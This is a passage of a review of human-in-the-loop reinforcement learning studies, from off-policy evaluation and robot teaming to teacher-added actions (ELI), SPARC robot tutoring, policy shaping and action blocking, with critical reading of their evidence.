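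This requirement is hardest to meet when the teacher is good. In the tutor example, confused children make a long pause 80% of the time and the others 30%. If the child's state stays the same for two steps and the actions are random, the chance of a long pause is 66% after another long pause and 41% after a short one. Among steps where the 90%-accurate teacher waited, the chances are 41% and 32%, because a child is probably following when this teacher waits. Inverting the table means dividing by the difference between the two chances, so a smaller difference magnifies errors in the data.

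The researchers tested a version of the method on simulated medical records in which a doctor's mood and impression of the patient were hidden. In a typical environment, importance sampling ranked the worse policy higher once the hidden factors had a moderate influence, while the new estimate stayed accurate. However, the test used ten million recorded episodes of only four steps each. In another environment, which they had deliberately searched for, the new estimate became unstable because the tables were nearly impossible to invert.

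### A firefighting robot and 26 people

*Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues, 2024) avoided confounding by using data from a random policy. The data come from a game in which a person has ten minutes to put out fires with a remote-controlled robot while repairing and refilling its water supply. In the original recordings, 18 people played four missions each. A controller switched the robot between manual and automatic at random every ten seconds, and also turned alarms on and off at random.

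Each mission involved about 60 random choices, so a new policy was unlikely to match a whole recording. The researchers therefore built a POMDP instead of reweighting episodes. Its hidden state was whether the team was performing well. They labelled every moment of the lowest-scoring quarter of missions as poor performance and every moment of the highest-scoring quarter as good. They then trained classifiers to predict these labels from heart activity, eye movements and use of the controls. The classifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 0.67 (guessing would score 0.5), and the POMDP accounted for their error rates.

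The researchers sampled 10,000 versions of the model to allow for errors in it, and tested six candidate policies on each. They chose the policy with the highest median result. Choosing by a lower percentile would have given more weight to avoiding bad missions. The chosen policy left the person in control while the team seemed to be doing well, and switched the robot to automatic when the belief in good performance fell too low.

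Twenty-six new people then played one mission under each of four policies:

| Policy | Mean fires put out | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 17.9 | 9.6 | 4 |
| Learned without a hidden state (always manual) | 22.7 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Learned with a hidden state | 23.4 | 5.7 | 14 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 5.0 | 9 |

Both learned policies did significantly better than random switching, which is good evidence that recordings from 18 people can produce a policy that works with other people. It is less clear that estimating the hidden state helps, because the two learned policies did not differ significantly, although the lowest score was much better with the POMDP. The always-automatic policy had the highest average score, and people found it the least demanding and the most fluent. Angelotti and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they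 think a person should stay in control during critical missions, but the game's score did not take human control into account.

The study also shows why an estimate from recordings may not hold for the next group of users. The same random policy averaged 22.1 fires with the original participants, significantly more than the 17.9 with the new ones. One person's resting heart-rate variability, which the system used as a baseline, also differed up to eightfold between missions.

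In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot with the help of brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a robot. The signals sped up learning when used to adjust the robot's estimates of how good its actions were, and the benefit shrank as the researchers added noise. But the labels used to decode the signals came from a near-optimal policy, so they may not match what the participants thought of the robot. The study also didn't have anyone interact with the trained robot.

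### Choosing what the robot should observe

Designers can also use off-policy evaluation to decide what a robot should observe and what reward it should learn from. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a policy offline for each candidate set of state variables, then ranked the candidates by their policies' returns, as estimated from the recordings.

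Their recordings came from nine people using NASA-MATB-II, a simulator in which a person tracks a target, monitors gauges, manages fuel and answers radio calls. Software had decided when to automate each task, so confounding is less of a concern than with a human teacher, provided the log included everything the software used. The candidates combined task information, physiological measurements such as heart rate, and estimates of workload. Their estimated returns, in millions, were:

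| State variables | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Task, physiology and workload | 58.52 |
| Task and physiology | 58.15 |
| Task only | 57.96 |
| Task and workload | 57.92 |
| Physiology only | 57.23 |
| Random policy, for comparison | 57.14 |
| Workload only | 57.12 |

The researchers chose task information and physiology because they judged that workload estimates added too little to justify the extra computation. Yet adding workload raised the estimate by 0.37 million, nearly twice the 0.19 million gained by adding physiology to task information. They reported no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether either gain is real.

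They chose among three reward functions by how clearly each separated a good policy from a random one. The average gap between the two policies was 2.10 for penalties alone, 2.17 for bonuses alone and 2.14 for a mixture. Their stated rule was to choose the function with the largest gap, which was bonuses alone, but they chose the mixture because it scored highest on two other measures of separation. None of these measures shows whether the reward reflects what the person wants from the robot.

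A test on a simulated lunar lander, where the researchers could check the true scores, gives mixed support for the method. The method ranked three sets of state variables correctly, but its estimates differed by less than 0.1%, while the true scores were 231, 94 and −15. The estimates were much less reliable as predictions of the scores themselves. For six policies with true scores between −211 and 139, the same kind of estimator gave values between 9,226 and 9,247, and it rated the policy that scored −211 above one that scored −154.

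Singh and colleagues then tested the chosen design with 19 new people. Each person worked with a rule-based assistant in one session and a learned assistant, either fixed or still adapting, in the other. With the fixed learned assistant, the average tracking error was lower than with the rule-based one (24.1 pixels against 26.2) and people responded to gauge problems faster, but fuel management failed more often (10.2% of the time against 5.4%). The adapting assistant had the fewest failures on radio calls but the most on gauges.

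These results show that a policy trained on recordings from nine people can help others with some tasks. However, no participant worked with an assistant trained with any of the rejected state variables or rewards, so the results don't establish that the ones selected using off-policy evaluation were right.

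## People inventing new actions for the learner

Brunskill's lecture slides *Human-in-the-loop RL* (2017) describe a tutoring system for reading histograms that stopped teaching some of the skills it covered. The system was searching for the policy that gave the best test results with the least practice. Practice didn't raise test scores on some skills, so the best policy was to skip them. The algorithm had worked correctly, but the exercises available to it were inadequate.

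Antonova (2016), in *Sample Efficient Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search*, describes the tutor in more detail. It taught eight skills, such as reading the x-axis and finding the centre of a distribution, through multiple-choice questions. After each answer, a policy decided whether to give another question on that skill or stop. The reward for each skill was

(skill score + bonus) / √(n + 1),

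where the skill score runs from 0 to 1, the bonus is 1 for students who get at least 70% on the whole test, and n is the number of practice questions. The system searched for a good policy while teaching 30 people online. Antonova then tried the best policy on ten more people, and it did at least as well on seven of the eight skills as giving everyone every exercise. With groups this small, the result is only preliminary.

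This reward penalizes practice heavily. Suppose a student would pass the whole test anyway and would get half the questions on one skill right without practice. Skipping practice on that skill earns 1.5. Even if three practice questions raised the skill score to a perfect 1, the reward would be 2/√4 = 1, so the policy should skip them. The flat test scores are therefore better evidence than the skipping that the exercises were inadequate.

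Schmucker (2025) used data from one million students to estimate the effects of more than 43,000 pieces of assistance, and trained policies to choose among them. But if none of the existing hints for a question works, more data won't solve the problem, and somebody has to write a new hint.

### Starting with a few actions

Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose that people keep adding actions while the learner is learning. A learner can't explore every possible action in tasks such as choosing a hint in an educational game, a sentence in a spoken conversation or a picture for an advertisement. A vocabulary of 1,000 words, for example, allows 10^30 ten-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. Designers usually write a few sensible actions and let the learner choose among those. This makes learning much faster, but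 those few actions limit how well even a perfect policy can do.

In the proposal, the teacher decides when to add an action and writes it, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses among the existing actions. A new algorithm picks the state where the teacher should add the next action. Without it, the teacher would have to search through large amounts of data to find where the content is failing, or might waste effort on states that hardly matter.

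The method assumes that there are few states, that the learner can observe all of them, and that the designer can list the possible outcomes of an action. After a hint, for example, a child might solve the step, ask for another hint or quit. The learner is given the reward for each outcome and the state that follows it, but not how likely each outcome is after each hint or what the teacher will write next.

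The usual rules for exploration don't work well for choosing where to add actions. A learner normally repeats a choice that has worked well, but after adding a good hint in one state, the teacher should probably turn to a different state, because the first now has less room for improvement. A learner also compares averages, but the spread of a teacher's suggestions matters too. Suppose hints for one problem are always worth 5, and hints for another are equally likely to be worth 1 or 9. Both average 5, but the better of two hints for the second problem is worth 7 on average.

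### Expected Local Improvement

The algorithm is called Expected Local Improvement (ELI). It estimates how much one more action would raise the value of each state, meaning the total reward the learner can expect from that state onwards if it chooses well. Let A be the set of actions available in state s, V(s | A) the state's value with those actions, and p(x) the probability density with which the teacher suggests a new action x. The expected gain is

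∫ [V(s | A and x) − V(s | A)] p(x) dx.

"Local" means that ELI measures the gain at the state itself. Measuring the gain in the learner's overall performance instead can leave the learner stuck. Suppose a child has to get through a warm-up exercise to reach the main exercise, and the tutor's actions are poor at both. A better warm-up would add little reward because the main exercise isn't yet worth reaching, and a better main exercise would add little because few children get that far. ELI still gives the main exercise a high score. Once the main exercise improves, reaching it is worth more, so a better warm-up could add more reward. The method therefore tends to work backwards from the states where the reward is.

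Nobody knows V(s | A and x) or p(x), so Mandel and colleagues simplify the formula in three steps.

A new action adds to the gain only if it is better than the existing ones, because the learner can ignore a worse one.

Second, the algorithm assumes that any better action is as good as possible. Let Vmax(s) be the value of the state if the new action always led to the most favourable outcome. The expected gain is then at most

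[Vmax(s) − V(s | A)] × P(the new action is better than the existing ones).

The last step is to estimate that probability. The algorithm treats each suggestion as a trial that succeeds if it beats the best action so far. It starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a Beta(1, 1) distribution where every success rate is equally likely. None of the n existing actions beats the best of them, so they count as n failures. The updated distribution is Beta(1, n + 1), with a mean of 1/(n + 2).

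The score for a state is therefore

[Vmax(s) − V̂(s)] / (n + 2),

where V̂(s) is the estimated value with the existing actions. In a task with a fixed number of steps, values also depend on how many steps are left, so the algorithm adds up each state's scores over all the time steps. The teacher then writes an action for the state with the highest total.

Suppose the most a tutor can earn on either of two problems is 10. On an addition problem, it has one hint and an estimated value of 4. On a subtraction problem, it has six hints and an estimated value of 2. The scores are

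addition: (10 − 4) / (1 + 2) = 2,

subtraction: (10 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 1.

The algorithm selects addition for the next hint. Subtraction has more room for improvement, but six hints have already failed to help much. If the new addition hint raises the value of addition to 7, the addition score drops to 3/4, and the algorithm selects subtraction next. If the hint doesn't help, the score drops only to 1.5, and the algorithm selects addition again. After three failed hints, the two problems have the same score.

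The estimate of 1/(n + 2) is slightly low if the teacher's suggestions are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of n + 1 such suggestions is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the last one is better than the first n is 1/(n + 1). The score also ignores the spread of the suggestions, although Mandel and colleagues point out that the spread matters. Three suggestions worth 5 each give the same score as three worth 1, 3 and 5, even though the more varied set is a sign that the teacher might still produce something much better.

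### Two kinds of optimism

ELI is optimistic about new actions, because it assumes that any improvement will be as large as possible. When the teacher has written few actions for a state, asking for another is the way to find out whether better ones are possible. ELI is also optimistic about existing actions that the learner has rarely tried. This lowers the score, because the learner should try the actions it has before anyone writes more.

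The main version of ELI estimates the value of existing actions by drawing ten models of the task that fit the data so far and using the most favourable. Suppose a state has one hint, which is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Before anyone has tried the hint, every success rate is equally likely, and the highest of ten random draws averages 0.91. The hint's estimated value is then 9.1, and the state's score is (10 − 9.1)/3 = 0.3. If the hint fails 20 times out of 20, the highest draw averages 0.13, and the score rises to 2.9. ELI therefore asks the teacher for a new hint only once there is good evidence that the existing one doesn't work.

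Measuring gains locally can favor a state that has plenty of room for improvement but is almost impossible to reach. The same rule protects against this. The learner has little data about such a state, so its optimistic estimate of the state's value stays high and the state's score stays low.

Mandel and colleagues also prove that ELI does not "starve" states, meaning it never permanently stops asking for actions at a state where important improvements are still possible. As the number of added actions grows without limit, the action set will eventually allow a policy within ε of the best possible with all actions. The proof assumes that after some finite number of actions at each state, further ones add at most ε to the state's value. It also assumes that the true probabilities come from the distribution the algorithm starts with, and that every state has two outcomes with the same next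 state but different rewards.

The researchers call this a fairly weak property, because an algorithm could achieve it just by occasionally choosing a state at random. The result is much weaker than a PAC guarantee, because it gives no limit on how many actions the teacher might have to write and concerns only whether good actions are available, not how long the learner takes to find them.

### Tests with simulated teachers

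Mandel and colleagues tested ELI in three simulated tasks, with a program in place of the teacher. Each state started with one action, and every 20 episodes the program added another at a state the algorithm chose. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Task | States | Possible outcomes | Possible actions per state | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverswim, a chain of states | 6 | 5 | 2 | 500 |
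| Marblemaze, a grid maze | 36 | 5 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Large Action Task | 13 | 273 | 2^20 (1,048,576) | 500 |

In the Large Action Task, the program added about 25 actions over the whole run, or roughly two per state, out of more than a million possible actions.

The researchers compared ELI with two simple rules, one that chose at random among the states the learner had visited and one that favoured the states it had visited most often. ELI earned more reward than both in all three tasks, and its advantage over random choice was especially large in Marblemaze. Favouring the most visited states did worse than random choice in Riverswim, where many of those states had no room for improvement, but better in the Large Action Task, where almost every state could still improve.

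They also tested a version of ELI that assumed each new action would be an improvement and limited the number of actions per state. It did worse than the full version in Riverswim and much worse in Marblemaze, which suggests that the 1/(n + 2) estimate is useful.

How the algorithm estimates the value of existing actions also matters. One alternative, MBIE, did slightly better than the main version in Riverswim but poorly in the Large Action Task. It considers all the outcome probabilities within a certain distance of those observed, and uses the most favourable. At 95% confidence, it starts to rule out some possibilities after about four trials of an action when there are five possible outcomes, but only after about 97 trials when there are 273. Until then, MBIE can rate an existing action as perfect however badly it has done, so it has no basis for asking for a better one.

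ELI's performance also depends on how well the designer describes the outcomes. When the researchers replaced Marblemaze's five outcomes with 96, one for every possible combination of reward and next state, ELI's lead over random choice shrank, though ELI still did well.

### Why bad suggestions can help

The teacher in these tests picked actions at random. Mandel and colleagues tried two other kinds of simulated teacher in the Large Action Task. One improved over time, with each new action having a 50% chance of earning more immediate reward than the best so far at that state and otherwise earning the same. This breaks ELI's assumption that suggestions always come from the same distribution, but ELI still did better than both simple rules.

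The other teacher was poor, and was less likely to suggest an action the higher its immediate reward. To show how bad these suggestions were, the researchers also tracked a policy that chose at random among the available actions, and it performed worse as the teacher added more actions. But the learner did very well with the same teacher, especially when ELI chose the states.

A poor teacher lowers a learner's performance less than the average quality of the suggestions would imply, because the learner needs only one good action in each state. Suppose actions are worth between 0 and 10, and the teacher is most likely to suggest those worth 0, with the likelihood falling linearly to zero at 10. A policy that chose at random among ten suggestions would average 3.3, while a learner that had identified the best of them would average 7.3. If the teacher were equally likely to suggest an action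 of any value, the best of ten would average 9.1.

This argument depends on the learner being able to test actions and reject the bad ones. If rejecting one bad hint takes 20 trials, rejecting nine takes 180. These trials do no harm in a simulation, but in a classroom each one gives a child a bad hint. If some actions could do serious harm, the learner would need a way to reject them without trying them.

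### A test with real teachers

Mandel (2017), in *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, then tested ELI with real people in Riddle Books, an online game about mathematical word problems. Players diagram the quantities in a story, then turn the diagram into an equation. They can ask for a hint when stuck, but the game's original hints were generic, such as pointing out that the total was missing.

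Two people with teaching experience wrote new hints. One had a master's degree in education and had taught in high schools for six years. The other had a doctorate in mathematics education and two years of experience. They saw the story, one or two typical student diagrams and a correct diagram, and wrote a multiple-choice question as a hint, which players had to answer correctly before continuing.

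The game randomly assigned each player to one of three conditions. Players in the control condition got only the original hints. In the other two conditions, the teachers added hints at places chosen by ELI in one and at random in the other. The teachers did not know which method had chosen each place. A learning algorithm decided which of the available hints to show and updated its policies every night.

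The reward depended on whether players mastered a set of problems. On the first set, quitting early scored −1, and reaching mastery scored 1 minus 0.05 for each level played, so a player who needed six levels scored 0.7. Only levels completed without hints counted towards mastery, so a hint increased the reward by helping the player with later levels, not just the current one.

Mandel had to revise the experiment several times. In the first version, ELI kept picking closely related states, because it put players with the same diagram in different states if, for example, they had asked for different numbers of hints. Mandel grouped these states and averaged their scores. The next version picked states that few players reached, because its "optimistic" estimates of existing hints were too low. In later versions, hints that highlighted part of the screen seemed to do slight harm, and the first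 people to write hint questions made too many mistakes, especially in grammar.

In the final version, the teachers wrote 15 hints for each method over three days, spaced about a week apart. New hints made up 34% of the hints shown to players in the ELI condition and only 4% in the random one. The 14 levels and 39 types of diagram gave up to 546 places for a hint, so hints in 15 randomly chosen places were unlikely to reach many players. The difference is good evidence that ELI directs teachers' work to places where players will see it, but it doesn't show that the hints helped, because the learning algorithm tends to show new hints often until it has estimated how good they are. Between the second and third rounds of writing, the share of new hints in the ELI condition rose and then fell, which suggests that many of them had no clear benefit.

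The total reward was negative, and it was 29% less negative with ELI than in the control condition. Mandel estimates that getting at least 15% more players to master the addition problems could produce a difference of this size. But only about 15 eligible players joined each condition per weekday, and the results were noisy. The random condition also appeared to do better than the control, although the two should have performed almost identically because 96% of the random condition's hints were the original ones. That gap was probably due to chance, which could also explain some or all of ELI's advantage. Mandel describes the results as preliminary.

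Writing useful hints was also hard for the teachers. Several people asked for more training, but Mandel doubted that anyone knew enough about the task to provide it. The system showed the teachers earlier hints so that they could avoid repeating them, but it didn't show how well those hints had worked.

Even careful revision of teaching material may not measurably improve learning. Carvalho, Koedinger and Aleven (2026) used student data to redesign four units of a middle-school mathematics tutor and tested the result with 123 students. Students who used the new version practised more skills and mastered more material in total, but their learning gains were no different from those of students who used the original. Earlier redesigns had succeeded with units that researchers chose because they seemed suitable for improvement, whereas Carvalho and colleagues chose theirs by topic. This fits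 the idea that where people direct their effort matters, although the study did not compare the two ways of choosing units.

### New actions from other sources

People sometimes add actions that the learner hasn't requested, as when a company adds products to its catalogue or an engineer gives a robot a new part. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) studies how a learner can use such actions without starting from scratch.

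They assume that actions have a hidden structure in which similar actions have similar effects. For a robot, the structure might be the direction and length of each movement. They show that the gap between the best policy using all possible actions and the best one using those available now is at most

γρεR / (1 − γ)^2.

γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and R is the largest reward for a single step. ρ is how sharply effects can change from one action to a similar one, and ε is the largest distance between an available action and its nearest neighbour. With γ = 0.9 and ρε = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.9R, which is 9% of the largest possible total reward. If new actions keep arriving from every part of the structure, the gap shrinks towards zero.

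The learner has two parts. The first chooses a point in an estimate of the structure, and the second turns that point into an available action. The second part learns by predicting which action caused each observed change of state, so it doesn't need rewards. When new actions arrive, only the second part has to change shape, and the learner can keep what it has learned about which kinds of action work in each state.

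ELI has no such way to generalize, so in Riddle Books the learning algorithm had to learn about every new hint from scratch. However, assuming that similar actions have similar effects is more reasonable for robot movements than for hints. Mandel warns that a seemingly small change to a hint could make a big difference to students.

ELI can use new actions from any source, not only people. The teachers in the simulations were simple programs, and a language model could propose actions for whichever state ELI picked. The results with the poor simulated teacher suggest that this could work even if most of the proposed actions were bad, as long as the learner could find the good ones.

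Testing the drafts would then become the main difficulty. If 15 players a day each tried one new hint, and each hint needed 20 trials, testing 100 drafts would take 133 weekdays, or about six months. A teacher could shorten this by discarding the worst drafts first, which would also keep misleading hints away from children. Near-duplicates could also cause problems, because ELI counts every action as a separate attempt. Ten rewordings of one idea would lower ELI's estimate of the chance of improvement as much as ten different ideas would, so it could move on from a state where a different kind of hint would have worked.

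### States the learner can't observe

ELI was designed for MDPs, not POMDPs. In Riddle Books, the state included the player's level, type of diagram, recent results and number of hint requests. It did not include what the player was thinking, and two players with the same diagram may have made different mistakes. The system could learn how well a hint worked on average for players in the same recorded state, but not which of them it would help.

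This can lead ELI to ask for the wrong kind of help. In the original hint example, if half the children are confused and the robot can't tell which, its best policy is to wait. ELI would estimate a low value for the state and ask for another hint. But hints with the same effects would also do worse than waiting, however many the teacher wrote.

The robot would do better if it could find out which children were confused. A teacher might happen to add an action that does this, such as asking "Which step are you on?" But if the recorded state doesn't include the child's answer, the learner can't use it to choose what to do next. The question would appear useless, and the learner would reject it.

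A version of ELI for POMDPs would have to score beliefs instead of states and give credit to actions that make them more accurate. The learner could also ask people for new observations. Brunskill's slides list both new sensors and new actions as things people can invent for a learner, and Mandel suggests future research on adding observations.

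## A teacher choosing a social robot's actions as it learns

With Expected Local Improvement, a person writes new actions for the learner to try. A person can also choose among a robot's existing actions while it works with someone. This suits social robots, which help people mainly by talking, gesturing and reacting. In *Toward supervised reinforcement learning with partial states for social HRI*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2017) argue that ordinary trial and error won't work for such robots because no simulator imitates people accurately enough for training, social interaction has no clear reward function, and a robot can't behave at random around people.

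A teacher who selects or vetoes the robot's actions protects the partner from bad choices, starting with the first session. The teacher also makes better use of scarce data. One robot tutor taught this way had 655 possible actions and carried out only about 1,200 during its training. Trying each possible action twice would have taken 1,310 and tested each in at most two situations. Each action the teacher picks gives the robot an example of something sensible to do in that situation. The main drawback is the time required of the teacher, so the approach is most useful if the robot gradually needs less supervision.

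### How SPARC works

That tutor used a method called SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies, which Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested with children in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*. The robot starts with no policy and learns as follows:

1. The teacher watches the interaction and picks an action on a tablet. The robot carries it out and stores it as an example, together with the situation.
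2. The robot compares the current situation with its stored examples, twice a second, and may suggest an action on the tablet.
3. The teacher can accept the suggestion, refuse it or pick something else. The robot stores an accepted action with a mark of +1 and a refused one with −1. If the teacher picks something else, the robot learns only from the teacher's choice.
4. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out its suggestion after a short delay.

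The delay is meant to reduce the teacher's work. As the robot's suggestions improve, the teacher should be able to step in less often. When training ends, the robot can run on its own by carrying out every action it suggests.

To choose a suggestion, the robot finds the stored example of each action that best matches the current situation. It favours actions that the teacher chose or accepted in similar situations and avoids those the teacher refused. The teacher can also mark which parts of the situation matter for an action. For example, if the teacher moves a hungry mouse towards wheat in a game, the mouse's energy matters but an eagle's position probably doesn't. Ignoring irrelevant details lets the robot generalize from a few examples.

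### A food-web game in two schools

Senft and colleagues tested SPARC in two primary schools with 75 children aged 8 to 10. Each child played a touchscreen game about food webs with a NAO robot, trying to keep ten animals alive by moving them to the plants or prey they could eat. The robot could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an item, or move an animal to hint at what it ate. These came to 655 actions when counted separately for each animal and item. The robot's input was a list of 210 numbers, including the animals' energy, the distances between items and the time since recent events.

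The researchers compared three groups of 25 children. One group had a passive robot that gave only the initial instructions, another had a robot that a teacher was training with SPARC, and the third had the trained robot acting alone. The same teacher trained the robot in all 25 training sessions, which together took a little over three hours. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who did not know how the algorithm worked or what the researchers expected to find, and who later became a co-author.

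In one session, the robot suggested congratulating the child. The teacher instead had it move the mouse towards some wheat, and six seconds later the child fed the wheat to the mouse.

The autonomous robot reproduced the timing of the teacher's actions. For each of the five common types of action, the researchers measured the time between the child last feeding an animal and the robot acting. The data were roughly five to eight times as likely if the supervised and autonomous robots had the same timing as if their timing differed. The autonomous robot used only actions that the teacher had demonstrated, but it used most types more or less often than the teacher had.

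Children who played with the supervised or autonomous robot discovered more of the correct links between animals and food than those with the passive robot, and the two groups did about equally well. The supervised robot also helped children keep the animals alive longer, but the evidence that the autonomous robot did so was weaker.

However, the extra links that children discovered in the game did not lead to better test results. On average, children achieved 0.12 of the possible improvement with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, differences too small to be meaningful.

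The teacher's measured workload did not fall either. The numbers of accepted suggestions, refused suggestions and actions the teacher started stayed roughly constant from the first child to the twenty-fifth. The teacher felt that the work became easier, but the robot made suggestions so often that there was sometimes no time to judge them. In a diary, the teacher admitted skipping good suggestions automatically. Another teacher might have relied on the robot more, so it is unclear from this study whether the constant workload was due to SPARC or to this teacher's habits.

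### Imitation without a measure of success

SPARC imitates its teacher rather than maximizing reward as the tutor in the hint example does. Its marks of +1 and −1 record only whether the teacher approved of an action. The robot never learns from how long the animals survived or how well the child did in the tests, so it cannot discover a better way to tutor than the teacher's.

Senft and colleagues also did not compare the trained robot with one that acted at random or followed hand-written rules, and they acknowledge that either might have done as well. Occasional encouragement and hints, even badly timed, may be enough to get children to try more animals.

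Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert*, later compared a taught robot with one that followed hand-written rules. A fitness instructor used the SPARC approach to train a humanoid robot, Pepper, to coach people through a treadmill running programme. Ten people started the 11-week study and nine finished. The same instructor helped write the comparison robot's rules, but left out jokes and instructions to speed up because it was hard to specify when they would be safe or welcome. With the taught robot, the instructor could choose these actions when the moment seemed right.

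Towards the end, the taught robot ran 28 sessions without supervision. Its mix of actions was similar to the instructor's. It also treated two runners differently when the instructor thought they needed different support, while the robot following hand-written rules treated them almost identically. Participants' comments also favoured the taught robot. *LEADOR* (2021) concludes that teaching produced better autonomous behaviour than the rules did. That is plausible, but the evidence is preliminary because it comes from nine people and consists of comments and patterns of behaviour, not fitness results. The taught robot also had more actions to choose from.

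The running coach learned what to do and for whom, but not when. It produced a suggestion every time it checked the situation, so the researchers limited it to one every 30 seconds. The way it scored actions may be part of the reason. Each score was the mark on the most similar stored example multiplied by

similarity = 1 − average squared difference between the two situations,

with every feature of a situation scaled from 0 to 1. Even if every feature differs by 0.3, the similarity is still 0.91, so almost any moment looks like one in which the instructor acted. Winkle and colleagues suspect that the algorithm was too simple, and that they should have treated doing nothing as an action the robot could learn.

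### Combining a person's choices with reward

Other methods combine a person's judgement with reward, so the learner can improve on what the person teaches it. In policy shaping, the person marks actions as good or bad. The learner uses these marks to estimate the probability that each action is right, and combines this with a probability based on the rewards it has received. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) gives the formula as

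P(a) = P_reward(a) × P_person(a) / Σ P_reward(a′) × P_person(a′),

where the sum runs over all the available actions.

Suppose a robot tutor can either give a hint or wait. Its experience of reward puts the probabilities of these actions at 0.6 and 0.4, while the teacher's marks put them at 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.12 for a hint and 0.32 for waiting, so the tutor gives a hint with probability 0.12/0.44, or 27%. If further experience raises the reward-based probability of a hint from 0.6 to 0.99, the tutor gives a hint 96% of the time despite the teacher's marks. Strong evidence from reward can therefore correct a mistaken teacher, but it can also override a teacher who cares about something the reward leaves out.

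With action advice, the person tells the learner what to do next. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) designed a version in which an instruction such as "right" keeps the learner moving right for several steps. The learner stores the advice for the states it passes through and follows it again whenever it returns to them, unless the person gives different advice. In all other states, it chooses actions by ordinary reinforcement learning.

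Unlike policy shaping, this method always puts the person's advice ahead of reward. In a simulated rescue game, four pieces of advice led the learner along a route that avoided radiation. That route took 12 steps and earned 100 points, while the shortest route took 10 steps and earned 102. A person who prefers the safer route may be happy to give up the two points.

Krening and Feigh then had 24 people train both kinds of learner in the same game. With action advice, the learner earned more reward on average, and people spent less time training it and found it less frustrating. The number of inputs they gave did not differ significantly between the methods. Advice probably worked better partly because "right" identifies a single direction, while "bad" rules out only one of four. But people giving advice used just four words, while people giving criticism could use any words they liked, and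 software had to classify each remark as positive or negative. Classification errors may have made policy shaping look worse.

The game was much simpler than a social interaction, but the study shows why researchers need to test these methods with people. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that experiments on policy shaping had used a simulated teacher. In Krening and Feigh's simulations, a program gave advice on a random 20% of steps. Making each piece of advice last longer improved the early results but worsened the later ones, because the learner kept walking into walls and the program was slow to correct it. A person would probably have noticed and stepped in.

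### Blocking actions without removing the best one

Policy shaping and action advice both depend on how the learner chooses its actions. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to guide any learner without knowing how it works. A program between the learner and its environment can change the actions, observations and rewards that pass between them. The program blocks an action by not carrying it out and sending the learner the unchanged state with a large penalty. The learner is then less likely to try that action again.

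Blocking can make learning safer and faster, but a person who misjudges an action could block the best one. Abel and colleagues give a condition under which this can't happen. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and let Q_H(s, a) be the person's estimate of that total. If every estimate is within β of the true value, the person can safely block any action for which

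Q_H(s, a) < max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β,

where the maximum is over all actions in that state. At worst, the person underestimates the best action by β and overestimates another by β. The best action can therefore look at most 2β worse than the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose a hint is worth 5, waiting 4 and a full tutorial −2. A teacher whose estimates can be wrong by up to β = 1 estimates these values as 4, 5 and −1. The teacher should block only actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest, which here means below 3. This removes the tutorial but keeps the hint, which is the best action even though the teacher prefers waiting. If the teacher were overconfident and took β to be 0.25, the threshold would rise to 4.5 and the teacher would block the hint.

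Any action that remains is worth at most 4β less than the best one. Abel and colleagues state the same limit for the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action. The learner could lose up to 4β at every step, so with a discount factor of γ, the total loss is at most 4β/(1 − γ), or 40β when γ is 0.9.

The researchers tested blocking with programs instead of people, because supervising a learner through long tests would be slow and tedious. In a ball-catching game, one program blocked moves that would have broken a speed limit. Without this program, the learner's total score over 400,000 actions was about five times worse, although the learner had mostly learned to avoid high speeds by the end. In a taxi game, another program stopped the learner from dropping off passengers at the wrong place, which increased the reward earned by two different learning algorithms.

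In a small task, a person can stop supervising once the learner has tried every dangerous action and the program has recorded each one. In a large task, a classifier would have to learn from the person's decisions to recognize danger in new situations. The person might have to supervise for a long time to provide enough examples, and any dangerous action the classifier missed would go ahead.

The condition is also hard to check for a social robot. A teacher may be sure that insulting a child is a bad idea but have little basis for putting an error margin on the value of a joke. The proof also assumes that the learner observes the full state, so it doesn't cover cases where the teacher sees more than the robot does.

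### How people teach robots

These methods depend on teachers giving accurate feedback, and recent studies have tested how well people do this. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, children marked a robot's answers correctly 89% of the time in a French vocabulary game and 74% of the time in a grammar game. The robot updated the value Q of each answer by

Q′ = Q + α(h − Q),

where h is +1 for "correct" and −1 for "incorrect", and α sets the size of the change. If the children's errors were equally likely for right and wrong answers, a right answer in the grammar game would receive an average mark of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The robot would still tend to learn the right answers, but more slowly. With 15 turns shared among six grammar questions, it would also have few chances to recover from a wrong mark.

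Teaching the robot may have helped the children too. Two weeks later, those who had taught it vocabulary scored 0.9 points higher than before the session, while those who had practised alone scored 1.7 points lower. There was no significant difference for grammar, although the paper's abstract emphasizes that task. The children who taught the robot vocabulary spent more than twice as long on each question, which might explain their advantage.

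Supporters of live teaching also hope it will help people trust the robot. *Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) tested this in a controlled study that varied how involved people were in the teaching. People who were more involved felt they had invested more of themselves in the robot, but they did not trust it more. Their opinions depended more on how the robot behaved and how clearly it showed what it was doing.

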